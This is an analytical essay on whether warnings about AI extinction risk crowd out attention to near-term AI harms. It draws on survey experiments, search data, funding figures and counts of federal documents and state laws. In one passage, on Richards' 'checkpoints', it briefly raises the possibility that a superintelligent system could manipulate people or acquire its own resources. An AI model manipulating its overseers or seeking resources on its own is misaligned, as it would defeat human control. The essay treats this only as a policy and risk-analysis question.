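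The argument depends on attention being finite. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Blake Richards and three co-authors wrote that people and institutions can attend to only so much and take cues from one another about what matters. They worried that a focus on AI extinction would draw attention away from dangers outside AI, such as climate change and nuclear war.

Punctuated equilibrium theory starts from the same premise, and committee and floor time are limited, but attention to one AI risk need not reduce attention to another. Suppose a committee holds 40 hearings a year, including six on AI, all about near-term harms, and then decides to hold four on catastrophic risk. If it keeps the total number of AI hearings at six, only two on near-term harms remain. If it cancels four hearings on farm subsidies instead, all six remain. The near-term share of AI hearings falls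 either way, to 33 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second, so a researcher who looked only at shares would find crowding out in both cases, though it occurred only in the first.

Attention to one AI risk might help legislators address others, since a committee that hires AI experts to study loss of control can also consult them about deepfakes.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction argument into separate claims and found little support for most of them. One claim is that talk of extinction leads politicians to write laws about future AI. They counter with the California deepfake bills that Governor Newsom signed in 2024, the year he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's 2023 order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. Another claim is that talk of extinction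 drives investment. They reply that ChatGPT probably caused both the talk and the investment.

Their examples show that politicians can deal with both kinds of risk in the same year, but not how many more near-term laws would have passed without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs may exist and that executives who press for self-regulation could distract from present harms. One of the paper's seven authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

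### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results.

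One group of participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks from AI, a second read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

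The table shows the effect of the existential headlines in points on each scale. The last column gives p-values adjusted for the 69 hypotheses the researchers tested, because with so many tests a few will look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
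| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and, in February, about immediate harm too. Only the May result for impact suggests distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after adjustment, and the larger June experiment did not replicate it. The unadjusted p-value for impact in June was 0.45, which implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is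 possible.

This is good evidence about how people react just after reading a few headlines, but a committee works under different conditions. Participants could give every risk a high score, while a committee chair has limited time and must choose between subjects. Lobbyists, party leaders and donors also influence that choice. Reading five headlines also differs greatly from watching weeks of evening news. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

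Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, said after the study appeared that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction among individuals, which the experiments tested, from distraction among the groups that lobby for policy. He thought events since Biden's order were evidence against the second kind too, because safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work. This is an informed opinion about lobbying, but no one has tested it as Hoes and Gilardi tested distraction among readers.

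### Grunewald's evidence from 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who compared several measures of attention before and after the warnings that spring. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics. He looked at five kinds of evidence and called each weak on its own.

The first was policy, where Grunewald pointed, besides Biden's order, to bipartisan bills in Congress on subjects including deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. By contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk at the British summit at Bletchley Park dealt with subjects related to existential danger. He gave this less weight because an international meeting has good reason to choose global threats.

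Second, Grunewald used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations from January 2022. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, the model predicted that searches for copyright would fall by 0.3 standard deviations (95 per cent interval: −0.4 to −0.1) and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League would rise by 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5). He described both effects as relatively weak.

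Only two other results were clearly different from zero. Searches for Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype, rose by 0.4, and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. The two increases, two decreases and ten unclear results show no general pattern of distraction.

The estimates are correct only if nothing outside the model, except general interest in AI, affected both kinds of search. Grunewald says this is not true. For example, a lawsuit by authors against an AI company could raise searches for copyright in a week when nobody was discussing extinction. The word "copyright" also covers far more than AI.

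Third, critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before. Fourth, their funding did not fall. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, though, so any effect of the warnings on funding might not have appeared by then.

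Grunewald was unsure whether climate change had drawn attention from more immediate environmental problems, such as air pollution. He concluded that the evidence gave "some reason to think" that concern about existential risk had not so far taken attention or money from present harms. His data end in 2023 and, apart from the policy examples, describe the public and campaign groups, so they cannot show what happened in legislatures during the much larger surge of 2026.

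### Near-term laws during and before the 2026 surge

American lawmakers kept acting on near-term harms when extinction dominated the news. In September 2026 the House passed its data-centre bill, and Newsom signed laws on chatbots and automated dismissals, although California's legislature had finished work on both in August. In 2025 California adopted its frontier safety law and its first chatbot law within weeks of each other.

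State bills against algorithmic discrimination are the best candidate for a near-term subject that was pushed off the legislative agenda, but they had nearly disappeared by July 2026, two months before the surge. If another AI risk displaced them, it was more likely companion chatbots or data centres, which state legislators were busy with. Opposition from employers and technology companies could also explain the decline on its own.

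These cases make a strong version of the distraction claim hard to defend, at least for American legislatures in 2025 and 2026. A weaker version could still be true. Congress has not resolved its dispute over children's online safety, and staff who spent September on kill switches might otherwise have worked on a compromise. To test this, researchers could count hearings and staff assignments on each near-term subject before and after 8 September, and compare the counts with those from the same weeks in earlier election years.

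### Waiting for something to happen

The opposite complaint is that the press neglects catastrophes because they have not happened yet. The risk of extinction became the top story on American television only after the incidents and the resignation of 2026. Senator Warner's remark about a "holy heck moment" suggests that lawmakers wait for events too.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that this is a dangerous way to treat an extreme risk, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that commercial aviation's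 record, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, is a rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone.

Price therefore thinks that *Nature* needed very strong evidence to dismiss the warnings and did not have it. One objection is that, by this reasoning, anyone could demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price answers that experts' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny. His principle justifies taking the possibility seriously, but editors cannot use it to decide how many stories to run, and it helps little when experts disagree as much as they do about AI.

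Richards and his co-authors see less need to act early. In Noema, they list several checkpoints that AI would have to pass before it could cause human extinction, such as an economy that runs without human labour. Passing each one would be a warning that the danger had become more pressing. If they are right, a press that waits for events will still report the danger in time. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would help once a superintelligent system existed, because it might manipulate people or find its own resources.

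The incidents of 2026 support part of each argument. They gave a visible warning without killing anyone, and politicians responded within days, but not with a federal law. Federal legislation is often slow even when it is uncontroversial. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* lists several measures that took more than a year to pass, including one on research fellowships at the National Weather Service that took 664 days. If a dangerous system appears less than two years after the first clear warning, coverage that begins with that warning may come too late for Congress to pass a law.

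### Growth, security and China

Economic growth and rivalry with China may displace both kinds of risk. A legislator who thinks the United States must build AI faster than China has a reason to oppose both discrimination audits and limits on frontier models. The White House's March 2026 framework would have overridden state laws of both types. The same reasoning affected California. Swoboda and colleagues note that Newsom's concerns about SB 1047 included the burden on the state's companies and their ability to compete.

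Federal documents give some support to this idea. Of the 684 documents in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, 415 mention national security and only 93 mention finance and insurance. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud, yet only 20 per cent of the documents on fraud and scams mention the sector. Banking laws that do not refer to AI may fill part of this gap, but the collection excludes them.

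The documents also mention the AI race in 251 cases, but usually briefly, and only 41 contain detailed measures to deal with it. The researchers counted the race as a risk because competition can push companies and governments to release unsafe systems, so the figure of 251 does not measure how many documents urge the country to win the race.

Rivalry with China can sometimes support safety measures. A senator worried about China may want the government to test whether a model can help make weapons, and stricter export controls have support in both parties. The growth of AI can also create harms that lawmakers then address, as with data centres. If rivalry displaces both kinds of risk, bills on discrimination and bills on frontier safety should both become rarer when competition with China dominates the news. If attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms, one type of bill should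 become more common as the other becomes rarer. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, but states passed both chatbot and frontier laws in 2025 while the federal government was emphasising competition.

### From coverage to law, risk by risk

The 684 documents allow a rough comparison between what the press covered and what the federal government wrote. The table's news figures, from the studies by Allaham and colleagues, give the share of articles on AI harms up to late 2024. Those marked "US" describe American articles, and the others cover 27 countries. The document figures run from 2020 to January 2026 and combine proposed and enacted measures, so they are the closest available approximation to a count of bills by risk.

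| Risk | News articles | Federal documents that mention it | Of these, with detailed measures | Laws by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 20% (US, with toxic content) | 13% | 37 of 87 | No general federal law; Colorado cut back its own |
| Fraud, scams and sexual deepfakes | No separate figure | 23% | 62 of 160 | Take It Down Act; deepfake laws in most states |
| Over-reliance on AI, including chatbots | 9% (US, human-computer interaction) | 12% | 24 of 82 | State chatbot laws |
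| Inequality and job loss | No separate figure | 5% | 7 of 36 | No general federal law |
| Environmental harm | 2% | 6% | 2 of 38 | State data-centre laws |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | No separate figure | 16% | 48 of 112 | State frontier safety laws |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 7% (all existential risks) | 6% | 10 of 38 | State frontier safety laws |

The average federal document mentions more risks than the average news article, so it is more informative to compare how the risks rank than to compare percentages. Job loss probably made up much of the socioeconomic and environmental category, the largest in American news, but it is among the risks that federal documents mention least. Security flaws in AI systems are the most common risk in the documents, at 49 per cent, although privacy and security ranked sixth of seven categories in American news.

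Federal documents do not consistently favour near-term harms over catastrophic ones. Weapons and cyberattacks appear more often than discrimination, and AI pursuing its own goals appears exactly as often as environmental harm and is addressed by more detailed measures. According to the researchers, government pays more attention to risks that fit existing areas of regulation, such as privacy and computer security, and less when a harm is indirect, builds up slowly, or has nobody clearly responsible for it.

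Some of these numbers may be wrong because an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents, and the researchers had first compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which uses the same classifications, reports that the model tends to find coverage of a risk where a text merely uses the language of governance. The count also gives a minor clause the same weight as a major presidential order.

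The largest gap in the evidence is on hearings. Stanford HAI sorts its witness counts by subject, not by risk, and a witness on national security might discuss cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or faster software purchasing. To fill the gap, someone would have to read the transcripts and sort the testimony into the same 24 categories.

Enacted laws favour near-term harms much more clearly than the documents do, as did news coverage up to late 2024. But there was still no federal law on job loss despite heavy coverage, so the press is at most part of the explanation.
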